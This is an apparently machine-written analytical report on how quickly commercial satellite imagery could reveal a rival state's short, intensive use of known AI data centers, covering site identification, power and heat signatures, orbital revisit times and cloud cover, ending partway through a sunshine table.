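# How quickly satellites can reveal a change at a known AI data center

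## Known AI sites, a weeks-long dash, and the steps from a change to a judgment

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that holds the specialized chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The largest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and researchers have used commercial satellite images to follow many of them from cleared field to finished hall. Detecting a change in how a finished data center is used is harder, but some proposals for keeping AI development peaceful assume that a state could use satellites to notice a rival turning its data centers to a sudden effort lasting only weeks, early enough to respond. Whether it could depends on orbits and weather, on how analysts work, and on what, if anything, such an effort changes on the outside of a building.

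### What the sites look like, and why the public knows where they are

Much of what the public knows about these sites comes from *data centers*, a database that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and run AI chips, with about 10 kilometers as a rough limit on the distance between them. Watching a single site may therefore take more than one image.

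The data hall is usually the largest building in view and has a flat, pale roof, but many warehouses look similar from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* distinguishes a data center by the machinery around its edges, where a warehouse has only trucks and loading areas. Epoch AI's *Methodology* looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

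The cooling equipment matters most here. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which the site has to push into the outside air. Air-cooled chillers do this with rows of boxes that carry many small fans; at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each box has 24. Cooling towers are bigger blocks with a few large fans. The equipment is much harder to see on some designs. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less common as chips pack more power into the same space.

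Backup generators, mostly diesel, look like thin boxes without fans, set in a regular row beside the hall. The substation, where power arrives from the grid, is typically a gray slab crowded with transformers and cables, although operators in China and the Gulf often put it inside a building. A site that makes some of its own power may also have gas turbines, recognizable by their round exhaust stacks, as at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis.

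Large AI data centers are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene alone will need more land than 450 soccer fields and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. American sites also need air quality permits because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit applications often contain addresses and blueprints. Companies and local newspapers provide further information. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

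The public list of AI data centers has grown fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) started with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44%. The latest count is 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the power the computing equipment itself can draw). Epoch AI estimates that the list covered 46% of global AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

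The gaps are uneven. Only three of the 86 sites in the September edition were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart drawn from Epoch AI's data. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the institute's count includes announced projects that may never have been built and sites too small for Epoch AI's list. Still, on public evidence, it is much safer to assume that an American data center's location is already known than that a Chinese one's is. Intelligence agencies presumably have longer lists.

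### The dash and its three cases

Here, a dash means an effort of a few weeks to gain a decisive AI capability using existing data centers. It can take three forms, which may occur together.

- Case A (reallocation): the owner moves chips that were already busy from other work, such as answering customers' queries, to the dash.
- Case B (switching on): the owner brings into use installed capacity that was idle or newly finished.
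- Case C (adding): the owner brings power, cooling or chips to the site during the dash.

A weeks-long dash is too short for building a large site. Among the sites in its first database, Epoch AI found that reaching one gigawatt of total power took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Even starting with a finished shell may take too long. For one Chinese hall whose structure was complete, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three more months to install all the servers. In Case B, then, the owner must have done most of the installing beforehand, and in Case C the additions must be things that crews can deliver and connect within days or weeks. Changes to the outside of the site would range from possibly none in Case A to trucks and new machines in Case C.

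### Finding a site, sizing it, noticing a change

Deterrence proposals, drafters of international AI agreements and independent trackers such as Epoch AI all rely on satellite monitoring. It is especially important to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence scheme based on threatened sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that the scheme works only if rivals can reliably observe one another's progress. Satellite surveillance also appears in six of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

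These users want different things from an image. Many of the agreement proposals would use satellite images to find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list satellite surveillance as a way to detect hidden capacity, while for sites already under supervision they list inspectors, cameras and checks on the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using satellite images, including infrared ones, to locate hidden data centers, with inspectors to follow up. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for a site above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, if the owner doesn't try to hide the site. They concede that this threshold rests on a single open-source analysis.

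Sizing a site means estimating how much computing it could do. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from its fans and dimensions, and works back to the power of the equipment inside:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term accounts for the heat given off by power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each were estimated to provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Estimates are not usually this close. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That is probably accurate enough to catch "major discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure", which is the role of satellites under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the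 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Noticing a change in what a site does is a different problem, and the only one this report considers from here on. A count of fans gives an upper limit on the power a site can draw, but not its utilization, which is the share of that capacity it is drawing at a given time. Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so a 500-megawatt site might draw 300 megawatts in one month and 400 in another with the same machines standing outside. Among the agreement proposals, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closest to addressing this problem, suggesting that thermal images could reveal whether a data center is in use. Detecting a dash requires more than that, because a site in Case A was already in use.

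Nuclear monitoring is a precedent for watching known sites by satellite. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to assess what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The agency can send inspectors if the images leave doubt, but a state watching a rival without an agreement has to resolve the doubt some other way or act despite it.

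### Four kinds of image, and the orbits behind them

| Imagery | What it records | Works at night | Works through cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-resolution optical (pixels of about 3 to 10 meters) | Reflected sunlight, in enough detail for cleared land and new buildings | No | No |
| High-resolution optical (pixels under 1 meter) | Reflected sunlight, in enough detail for vehicles and single machines | No | No |
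| Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) | Echoes of the satellite's own microwave pulses, which vary with the shape, roughness and material of a surface | Yes | Yes |
| Thermal infrared | Radiation that surfaces emit according to their temperature | Yes | No |

Ground resolution is the width on the ground of one image pixel, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. A cooling fan at the Omaha site is 5.5 meters across. In the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have 10-meter pixels, the fan fills about a quarter of a pixel and blends into its surroundings. With 3-meter pixels it is a smudge not quite two pixels wide. At 50 centimeters it spans 11 pixels and looks like a circle. The Federation of American Scientists gives 50 centimeters as the coarsest resolution at which an analyst can identify the main features of a data center, but identifying the small fans on air-cooled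 chillers generally requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters.

Most optical imaging satellites fly in sun-synchronous orbits. Such a satellite circles the Earth roughly from pole to pole in about a hundred minutes while the planet turns beneath it. If the plane of its orbit kept a fixed direction relative to the stars, the satellite would pass over a given town a little earlier each day as the Earth moved around the Sun. Engineers prevent this drift by tilting the orbit a few degrees away from the poles. The extra pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge then turns the orbital plane by about one degree a day, which matches the Earth's motion around the Sun.

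The satellite passes over a place at about the same local time on every visit, around half past ten in the morning for Sentinel-2. Shadows fall in nearly the same way from one week to the next, and the site is at the same point in its daily routine, so an analyst can compare two images fairly. But the satellite never records the site in the late afternoon or at night, and an owner who knows the orbit can predict when it will pass. Radar satellites do not depend on daylight, so their operators have more freedom in choosing an orbit.

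### The chain of delays

Between the start of a dash and the moment when somebody concludes that one is under way, several things have to happen in order:

1. The change begins. Someone reassigns chips, switches on a hall or sends for equipment.
2. The change becomes visible outside.
3. A satellite passes within range of the site.
4. The view is usable, meaning that the image is clear and sharp enough for the question asked.
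5. The satellite's operator delivers the image.
6. An analyst compares it with the baseline, the record of how the site normally looks and varies.
7. The analyst reaches a judgment.

The interval between two opportunities to image the place is the revisit time, and the stretch from taking the image to the judgment is the turnaround. Warning time is what remains of the dash at the end:

Warning time = length of the dash − (time until the change is visible + wait for a usable look + turnaround)

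A government can spend money to shorten some of the delays in this subtraction. It can buy more images or launch more satellites to reduce the wait for a usable look, and it can also pay for a faster turnaround. But spending doesn't help if the change never becomes visible. Some steps may also have to be repeated, because if clouds cover the site or an image leaves the analyst undecided, the analyst has to wait for another pass.

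Epoch AI's record of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much time can pass between judgments even at a known site. On March 5, 2026, a crane still stood over Building 4 and no water vapor rose from its cooling towers, so the analysts judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. In their next entry for the building, dated May 12, cars were parked in front and some of the fans showed colored smears, which moving blades leave because the sensor records each color a fraction of a second apart. The analysts judged the building operational, but it could have become so at any time in the 68 days between the entries. For the neighboring Building 5, the gap was 98 days. A dash of a few weeks could begin and end within either gap. Globaia makes the same point about the whole database, where passes in June and November don't show what happened in August.

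Those gaps are a poor guide to how often a worried government could look, because Epoch AI buys images to keep a database current and has no reason to check every day. They are a better guide to how well the images establish a baseline of normal activity. The Horinger page has seven high-resolution images in all, the latest from August 20, 2026, and an analyst who had only those would have very little idea how many fans run there on an ordinary day.

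## What a dash changes on the outside of a finished data center

A satellite can reveal a dash only if the dash changes something outside the building. From here on, an observable change means one that alters something outside by more than its normal variation. Exceeding normal variation is the harder condition to meet, because at a finished data center fans already speed up and slow down, trucks come and go, and crews start the backup generators for tests. A dash has to push one of these beyond its usual range or bring something new to the site.

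### Case A: busy chips already draw most of their power

When an owner moves busy chips to a dash, only the heat can change outside, because no equipment arrives and no idle hall starts up. The site gives off more heat only if the chips draw more power in the dash than in their previous work.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports how much power servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado drew during different kinds of work. Each server holds four Nvidia H100 chips and two ordinary processors, with a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts. The team logged the power ten times a second.

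| What the equipment was doing | Measured power | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, idle | 72.5 W | 10% |
| One chip, stress test | 696 W | 99% |
| One server, idle | about 420 W | 12% |
| One server answering a heavy stream of requests | about 2.8 kW | 80% |
| Sixteen servers training an image generator | about 12 to 48 kW | 21% to 85% |

An idle chip that starts work draws up to ten times as much power. But the chips in Case A were already working, and switching from one kind of work to another changes power draw much less.

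Power use during inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, levels off early as the request rate rises. A server in Colorado drew about 2.8 kilowatts at a steady 25 requests per second, and sending requests faster made answers slower without adding much power. According to *WattGPU* (2026), which covers 42 language models, when chips work through a large batch of requests with no customer waiting, most stay close to 100% busy and draw nearly their rated power whichever model they run. Even a perfect record of a site's heat would therefore not show which model its chips were running.

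A dash would probably include reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and software adjusts the model according to their scores. Generating the attempts resembles batch inference, so the chips probably draw close to their rated power while doing this. That estimate extrapolates from the batch measurements, and pauses between steps could lower the average power.

Power use rises and falls repeatedly during the training of a large model. Thousands of chips each compute on their own share of the data, then all stop at once to exchange results before the next round. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power readings from a large training job. The chips draw close to their rated power while they compute and can fall close to idle power while they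 exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power draw drops by 80% almost instantly. For 50,000 H100s, rated at 700 watts each, that would be a swing from 35 megawatts to 7 and back.

These swings would not help satellite observers. In the data from Choukse and colleagues, most of the fluctuation lies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, too fast for the temperature of the water and metal in a cooling system to follow. Operators also have reasons to remove the swings, because swings of tens of megawatts can damage generators and electricity companies may limit how fast a customer's load can rise or fall. Choukse and colleagues therefore tested software that gives a chip meaningless arithmetic whenever its activity drops. The software could hold the chip's power draw as high as 100% of its rated power.

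Meta runs similar software at full scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site where about 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips can work on a single training job. The filler arithmetic, which can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, removed the pulses from the whole cluster's power draw and slowed the job by less than 3%. From the outside, a training site with this software looks like a steady source of heat.

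### Whether a dash would flatten the daily cycle

A site that serves customers has a daily rhythm in its power use, and a dash that worked through the night would remove it. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes individual chips that shift rapidly between reading a request, which takes a lot of power, writing the answer, which takes less, and waiting. Across many thousands of chips that are out of step with one another, these shifts largely cancel, so the site's total power use mostly follows customer demand.

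Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1-megawatt site of this kind for a year, using a demand pattern from Microsoft's records of real requests. The load rose after 9 in the morning, fell after 10 at night and was lower at weekends. They repeated the simulation with an average of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the servers occupied. They call this utilization, but it measures occupied servers, not power. The daily cycle was clear at the middle levels and faded at 80%, where the servers were full for much of the day. Peak power was about twice the average at 40% occupancy and 1.2 times the average at 80%.

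They also simulated a 10-megawatt site that ran training and fine-tuning jobs for many users. At 80% occupancy, its median load was 7.00 megawatts and its highest load of the year was 7.32 megawatts. It ran within 5% of that peak half the time, so a dash could hardly make its load flatter.

Operators of real AI sites have strong reasons to run them the same way. Ardestani and colleagues write that power now limits AI development more than the supply of chips does, and that unused power means lost computing capacity. Meta's equipment plan left the average main switchboard with about 160 kilowatts to spare out of 3 megawatts, roughly 5%. According to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026), the load of a training run rises steeply at the start and then stays high and nearly constant for days or weeks. A site in the middle of such a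 run has almost no room to draw more. A visible change is most likely at sites that mostly serve customers and are only half full.

Even at those sites, the time of the image matters. A dash differs most from a normal day in the small hours, when only a thermal sensor could record the difference. A satellite that passes at 10:30 a.m. captures the site when demand is already climbing, so a dash stands out less.

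### A site with 300 megawatts of IT capacity

AI training campuses now range from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), so a site with 300 megawatts of IT capacity is a modest example. Suppose that it normally runs at 75% utilization and that a dash raises this to 90%:

Load before = 0.75 × 300 MW = 225 MW

Load during the dash = 0.90 × 300 MW = 270 MW

Rise = 45 MW, and 45 ÷ 225 = 20%

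The increase in load depends heavily on how hard the site was already running. If it had been running at 60%, the bottom of the range Epoch AI considers typical, the same dash would raise its load by 50%. The increase would be 12.5% if it started at 80%, and about 6% if it started at 85%.

The figure of 90% may also be too high. In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the training site never drew more than about 73% of its rated power and the customer-serving site never more than 80%, even with every server occupied, because jobs rarely push every component to its limit at once. Companies know this and fit more machines onto a given power supply than the ratings would suggest, so a real site can use a larger share of its supply than the simulated ones did.

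Customer demand alone can raise the load by 20%. In the simulated customer-serving site, the standard deviation of the load was about 28% of the average at 60% occupancy and about 20% at 80%. A 20% rise seen in a single look could therefore easily be an ordinary busy hour.

Repeated looks help because a dash keeps the load up for weeks, while busy hours come and go. If the looks were independent and the measurements perfect, the average of nine looks would be uncertain by about 7%, a third of the rise in the example. But neighboring days resemble one another and no sensor is perfect, so a careful observer would want more than nine. The load at a site in the middle of a long training run varies far less, so a 20% rise would stand out quickly, but such a site usually has no room for a rise that large.

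Weather also complicates the comparison. Meta budgets each 3-megawatt main switchboard for 2.7 megawatts of computing and 300 kilowatts of machinery such as cooling. Ardestani and colleagues show records for one switchboard from the first ten months of 2025, in which the machinery drew more power in summer and exceeded its budget for short periods. Cooling equipment has to work harder on a hot day to remove the same heat, so if the fans were busier in July than in April, the difference would mostly reflect the weather. Optical images wouldn't reveal even that difference because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, they do not show how fast a fan is turning.

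Maintenance and accidents cause larger steps in load. Meta's site has five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. If the site were fully busy and the company closed one building for repairs, the load would fall by a fifth. Reopening it would raise the load by 25%, more than the dash in the example. When a training run ends with no other work in the queue, most of the load also disappears until the next run starts. In Virginia in 2024, data center load fell by 1.5 gigawatts within 82 seconds after a fault on a transmission line, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability (cited in Vercellino et al.).

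An owner who expected to be watched could hide the rise altogether by running filler arithmetic, which Meta uses to smooth its training load. The filler could keep the 300-megawatt site at 270 megawatts all year. During a dash, useful work would replace the filler, and the heat would stay the same. The extra 45 megawatts would come to about 394,000 megawatt-hours a year, or about $24 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. That is small compared with the billions of dollars that the chips in such a site cost.

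In Case A, optical and radar images would show no change, with or without such a trick. Detection therefore depends entirely on whether a thermal sensor can distinguish a 45-megawatt difference from ordinary noise.

### Why outside estimates have to assume a utilization

Researchers who estimate electricity use from the outside run into the same obstacle. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a study led from Harvard, compiled a list of 403 large American data centers that operated between May 2024 and April 2025 and checked the sites against satellite images. They had locations, floor areas and power capacities, but for the load itself they had to use an assumption:

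Electricity used = power capacity × hours in the year × load factor

The load factor is utilization averaged over the year. The 403 sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, or about 16 gigawatts together. At full capacity, they would have used about 141 terawatt-hours in the year. Guidi and colleagues estimated that the sites used 68 terawatt-hours at a load factor of 0.48, 82 at 0.58, 93 at 0.663, and 99 at 0.70. They treat 0.58 as the central case because it agrees with models of how power flows through such buildings.

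The highest of these estimates is 46% above the lowest, for the same buildings in the same year. Guidi and colleagues compared their totals with a national figure of roughly 120 terawatt-hours for large data centers, which they derived from the International Energy Agency. Their totals came to between 56% and 82% of that figure, but this didn't narrow the range because any share within it is plausible for an incomplete list. They also couldn't use the data to separate power for AI from power for general-purpose computing, as Brownstein notes in Harvard's announcement of the study.

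Forecasters face the problem too. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) uses equipment shipments and a model of each device's electricity use to estimate that American data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030. When the report assumes that AI servers draw more power while idle and spend more of their time working, the estimate rises to 782. That is again a 20% increase, with no additional machines. Changing the number of devices or the lifetime of the chips moves the estimate less, to between 578 and 664.

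The utility meters each site's true load and the operator monitors it, but large cloud companies rarely publish such data, which they regard as commercially sensitive. A state that obtained a rival's meter readings would know more about Case A than one with a fleet of optical satellites.

### Case B: a building that starts to work

Commissioning is the testing and start-up of a new building's equipment. The Federation of American Scientists lists it as the last stage of construction, after the cooling equipment and substations are in place. Crews usually energize the transformers first, then the main switchboards, then the smaller boards and panels. They test the cooling and backup power under load before the computing equipment takes over, often using load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for servers.

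At Meta's site, the owner can bring capacity into use one panel at a time or, if the racks are already installed and tested, one building at a time. A panel, the smallest unit, feeds a group of racks and carries up to 197.5 kilowatts. A main switchboard carries about 3 megawatts, each data hall has three of these switchboards, and four halls make up a building of about 30 megawatts.

On the 300-megawatt site, one such hall is 2.5% of capacity and one building is 10%, so matching Case A's 45-megawatt rise would take a building and a half. Case B may add no more total heat than Case A, but it adds the heat in one place, while Case A spreads it across cooling equipment that was already busy. A building full of idle servers, at the 12% of rated power that Vercellino and colleagues measured, gives off 3.6 megawatts of heat. At the 80% they measured for heavy inference, it gives off 24 megawatts,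 nearly seven times as much. If the servers had been switched off, the building would start from almost no heat.

That is far outside the normal variation of an unused building. It is also easier to judge, because an analyst can compare the building with its neighbors in the same image and the same weather. Fans that were still begin to turn, and in cold weather vapor may begin to rise from towers that had none. Epoch AI's analysts looked for these signs at Horinger. The change is less clear when the idle capacity is one hall in a building that is otherwise running. Filling the last of four halls raises the building's load by a third, and its cooling fans were already turning.

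In Case B, the hard part is interpreting the change. Companies regularly commission new halls, and a hall that opens on schedule for ordinary customers looks the same as one that opens for a dash. Load banks used in testing can also make a building reject a lot of heat while none of its chips are computing.

Grid supply can arrive in even larger steps. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI's Colossus data center was receiving 150 megawatts and would receive another 150 in the fall through a substation then under construction. The Federation of American Scientists found that substation in satellite images and correctly estimated its capacity by comparing its size with that of an existing one. A substation takes long enough to build that an observer who checks every few months will see it before it is finished, but the images do not show the day it is switched on.

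### Case C: the gas turbines at Colossus

A site that already uses all its power gains little from extra chips unless the owner also brings more power or takes out older chips. Power equipment is large and has to stand outdoors, which makes it the most visible thing that an owner could add during a dash. The best-documented example is again Colossus. The Federation of American Scientists pieced together what happened:

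- In 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site.
- On March 31, 2025, a photographer in an airplane, on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, took pictures that showed 35.
- After complaints from the public, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines.
- In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones.
- A satellite image of October 19, 2025 showed 12.

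The number of turbines normally stays almost constant, while the heat of a busy site varies with the season and the hour. An analyst with a clear, sharp image can therefore detect even a handful of new turbines by counting them, and needs no statistical analysis to detect an increase from 15 to 35.

The discovery in Memphis was easier than it would be for a state watching a rival. The pictures came from an airplane, which a foreign government could not send over the site, although the Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images would have served the same purpose. The public could also compare the number of turbines with a permit. Without one, an observer would need earlier images of the site to know that 20 of the 35 turbines were new. The photographs show the number of turbines on only one day, and the extra ones could have arrived at any time over several months. The episode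 is good evidence that an owner can add a lot of generating equipment to a working data center, but weaker evidence that it can do so within a few weeks.

According to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, the rapid power swings of training make it hard to rely on simple gas turbines alone, and operators often need to combine them with other sources. Batteries can absorb the swings, and analysts can also count the battery containers in satellite images. Filler arithmetic can reduce some of the swings without adding any equipment outside.

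An owner could instead replace old chips with new ones and leave the power supply alone. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts of GB200 chips deliver about 1.9 times the computing throughput of 150 megawatts of H100s, so a complete swap would nearly double the site's throughput while its heat stayed the same. But the swap would be slow. At Meta's site, the engineers ruled out even moving AI racks, since that would mean re-laying large amounts of optical fiber and disrupting the work. Epoch AI allows three months to fill one finished Chinese hall, which also suggests that a swap would be slow.

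Chips that arrive during a dash have to come by road, but by a rough estimate a satellite would catch few of the deliveries. Meta's racks hold 36 chips each, so 83,000 chips fill about 2,300 racks, and each of these needs two racks of cooling equipment beside it. That makes about 6,900 racks for 150 megawatts, or roughly 2,100 for an extra 45 megawatts. If a truck carries ten racks, delivering the 2,100 takes a little over 200 trips, or seven or eight a day for four weeks. If each truck then stands at the dock for an hour, a single image will on average show fewer than one of them, and a busy site receives trucks on ordinary days too.

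### Vehicles, guards, generators and vapor

A fuller parking lot is weak evidence of a dash at a site that was already busy. Cars and trucks are the most obvious sign of activity at a finished site, but the Federation of American Scientists does not consider them a significant indicator, because they show only that staff are probably there. A dash also doesn't need many more people on site, since engineers can start a training run from another city. Construction traffic makes vehicles even harder to interpret. The October 2025 satellite image of Colossus, which was already operating, shows a full parking lot next to an unpaved yard with what are probably mobile containers. Cars are more useful as evidence at a building that had none before, as in Epoch AI's assessment of Horinger.

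A government that took over a data center for a dash might post guards, close a road or put up a second fence. High-resolution images are sharp enough to show fences, gates and checkpoints, and these rarely change from one week to the next, so a new one would be noticeable. Guards are harder to see because a standing person covers only a pixel or two from above, even in these images. A new checkpoint could also be a response to protests or a theft. An owner who wanted to avoid attention could choose not to tighten security.

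Backup generators are a better sign if they run for a long time. Routine tests, commissioning and grid failures usually keep them running for hours. An owner short of grid power could run a whole row of them day and night, and a week of that with no local power failure would be hard to explain as routine. It makes sense to check for a power failure first, because a fault miles away can push a large amount of data center load off the grid at once, as in the Virginia event.

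Whether a cooling tower's plume is visible depends at least as much on the air as on the heat the tower gives off. A plume becomes visible when warm, moist air from the tower mixes with colder air and the water condenses. The same load can produce a thick white cloud on a January morning and nothing visible on a July afternoon. A missing plume on a cold day, as at Horinger in early March, is therefore more informative than a visible one. Many sites use air-cooled chillers or dry coolers, which evaporate little or no water and produce no visible plume in any season.

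## Revisit time and usable looks: what daily coverage delivers

New turbines or a plume over a previously idle building give warning only if a satellite photographs them during the dash. Several satellite systems photograph almost all of the world's land on a fixed schedule, without waiting for an order. Operators describe this schedule by its nominal revisit time, such as "daily" or "every five days", which depends only on how often the orbits bring a satellite within range of the site. Analysts get fewer images than the schedule implies because satellites stop for maintenance and tests. Even fewer are usable, because many show mostly cloud.

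### How orbits set the nominal revisit time

Each Sentinel-2 satellite photographs a strip of ground 290 kilometers wide. According to CNES (2018), the French space agency, it flies 786 kilometers up, where a trip around the Earth takes about 100 minutes. That makes about 14.3 trips a day, so at the equator:

Width covered per day = 14.3 × 290 km ≈ 4,150 km

Time to cover the whole equator = 40,075 km ÷ 4,150 km per day ≈ 10 days

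The European Space Agency (ESA), which built the system for the European Union, gives the same figure. Its *Sentinel-2 Mission Guide* lists a revisit time of 10 days at the equator with one satellite and 5 days with two, "under cloud-free conditions". The guide also lists 2 to 3 days at mid-latitudes, but only sites where neighboring strips overlap get passes that often. The strips overlap because the circles of latitude get shorter toward the poles. At 40 degrees north, close to the latitude of Horinger, the overlaps cover roughly a third of all places, and sites elsewhere still get a pass only every five days.

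Sharper daily images require many more satellites, because a sharper camera usually covers a narrower strip. If the strip were 25 kilometers wide, one satellite would cover about 360 kilometers of the equator in a day, and a daily service would need more than a hundred satellites. The American company Planet provides daily images this way, with a large fleet of small satellites called PlanetScope.

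### The routine systems in late 2026

The pixel sizes of Planet's satellites and the figures for Landsat, the American government's system, come from Friedland and Holloway's *Satellite Thermal Imaging for Solar Infrastructure Assessment*. The revisit times are all operators' claims about where satellites will be, not about how many clear images result.

| System | Pixel size | Stated revisit time | Local time of pass |
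|---|---|---|---|
| PlanetScope | 3 to 4 m | Daily | Mid-morning |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days with two satellites | 10:30 a.m. |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 30 m | 8 days with both satellites | 10:12 a.m. |

Planet has also announced Owl, a successor to PlanetScope with pixels of about 1 meter. Owl can provide daily images only once enough of its satellites are in orbit. An observer planning for late 2026 should therefore count on daily images at 3 to 4 meters and regard daily images at 1 meter as only a possibility.

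The number of Sentinel-2 satellites in orbit can differ from the number doing routine work. eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2*, last updated in December 2025, lists three: Sentinel-2A, launched in 2015, 2B in 2017 and 2C in 2024. ESA had intended 2C to replace 2A. European Spaceflight's *Sentinel-2A Given One-Year Exceptional and Temporary Extension* reports that 1,683 users signed a petition to keep 2A working, partly because a third satellite would shorten the revisit time, and that ESA granted it an extra year from March 2025.

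The third satellite, Sentinel-2A, did not always add new dates. ESA's *Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2B Tandem Acquisitions* announced that from January 13 to March 8, 2026, 2A would stop its normal imaging and photograph the same scenes as 2B to improve measurement quality. A dash could start and finish within those eight weeks. ESA's *Sentinel-2 explores night vision* (2026) describes 2B and 2C as leading the mission and 2A as close to the end of its working life. Five days is therefore the safe revisit figure for most sites, though 2A may provide additional passes.

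The images also take time to arrive. Sentinel-2 sends its data to ground stations in Italy, Spain and Svalbard, or by laser through a relay service, and ESA then processes it into images. A day from pass to download is a reasonable allowance for both Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope. At most sites, that is short compared with the wait for a clear sky.

### What pixels of 3 to 10 meters can show

Medium-resolution images are good at showing changes in large areas of ground, and monthly images are enough to track construction. Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 images to date land clearing and roof completion because they are free and frequent. The research company Cleanview used satellite images to check on Project Matador, a data center planned by Fermi America. Fermi said on its website that the first stage of construction was complete, but the images showed that no building had begun to rise and that there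 was no progress from month to month.

At a finished site, an analyst would use the same images to look for bare ground that suddenly fills up. Suppose an owner brings in 20 gas turbines, as many as the extra ones at Colossus, and each takes up 300 square meters including the space around it. Together they would cover 6,000 square meters, or 60 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and almost 670 in an image with 3-meter pixels. The analyst would notice that the ground had changed color but would have trouble telling turbines from batteries or parked containers.

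A large new shelter would be just as noticeable. Meta has begun putting up tents powered by off-grid gas turbines at its Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, according to Cleanview. Crews can put up a tent faster than a permanent hall, so tents are one of the more plausible additions in Case C, but that doesn't necessarily mean crews could also bring in the chips, cooling and power within a few weeks.

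Single vehicles are too small to count in 3-meter images. A large truck, about 16 meters long and 2.5 meters wide, appears as a faint line five pixels long and less than one pixel wide. A car covers less than one pixel, and less than a tenth of a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. An analyst may notice that a parking lot looks fuller but cannot count the cars. With Owl's 1-meter pixels, an analyst could count trucks and probably turbines, but a small cooling fan would still be only about one pixel wide.

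A vapor plume can stretch for hundreds of meters on a cold morning, long enough to appear even in 10-meter pixels if it drifts over dark ground. It is easy to miss over a pale roof or snow. More frequent images do not help with Case A, where only the heat changes.

The one real advantage of daily images over sharper, less frequent ones is that they can date a change. At Colossus, a daily record with 3-meter pixels would probably have narrowed the arrival of each large batch of turbines to the days between two clear images. It would also have shown the yard in the months before, which is the start of a baseline. An analyst who notices a new patch in the daily images can order a sharper image of that spot.

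### How often the sky is clear

The number of usable looks depends first on cloud cover. *Remotely Sensed High-Resolution Global Cloud Dynamics for Predicting Ecosystem and Biodiversity Distributions* (Wilson and Jetz, 2016) mapped cloud in squares about 1 kilometer across, using 15 years of twice-daily satellite images, and checked the map against observations from 5,388 weather stations. The median place had cloud on 51% of days, and the cloudiest regions, which include Southeast Asia and the Congo basin, had it on 80% or more.

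Regional averages can mislead because cloud cover in many places changes sharply over a short distance, often near mountains, so it helps to use weather stations close to the data centers. The table compares sunshine near three American AI sites with sunshine in Guiyang, the capital of China's Guizhou province and a center of the country's data industry. The American figures come from NOAA's *Comparative Climatic Data For the United States Through 2015* and cover 1965 to 1983. The Guiyang figures are the China Meteorological Administration's averages for 1991 to 2020.

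| Place | Nearby site | Sunshine, whole year | Sunshine, January | Sunshine, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Stargate | 69% | 63% | 80% |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Colossus | 63% | 51% | 74% |
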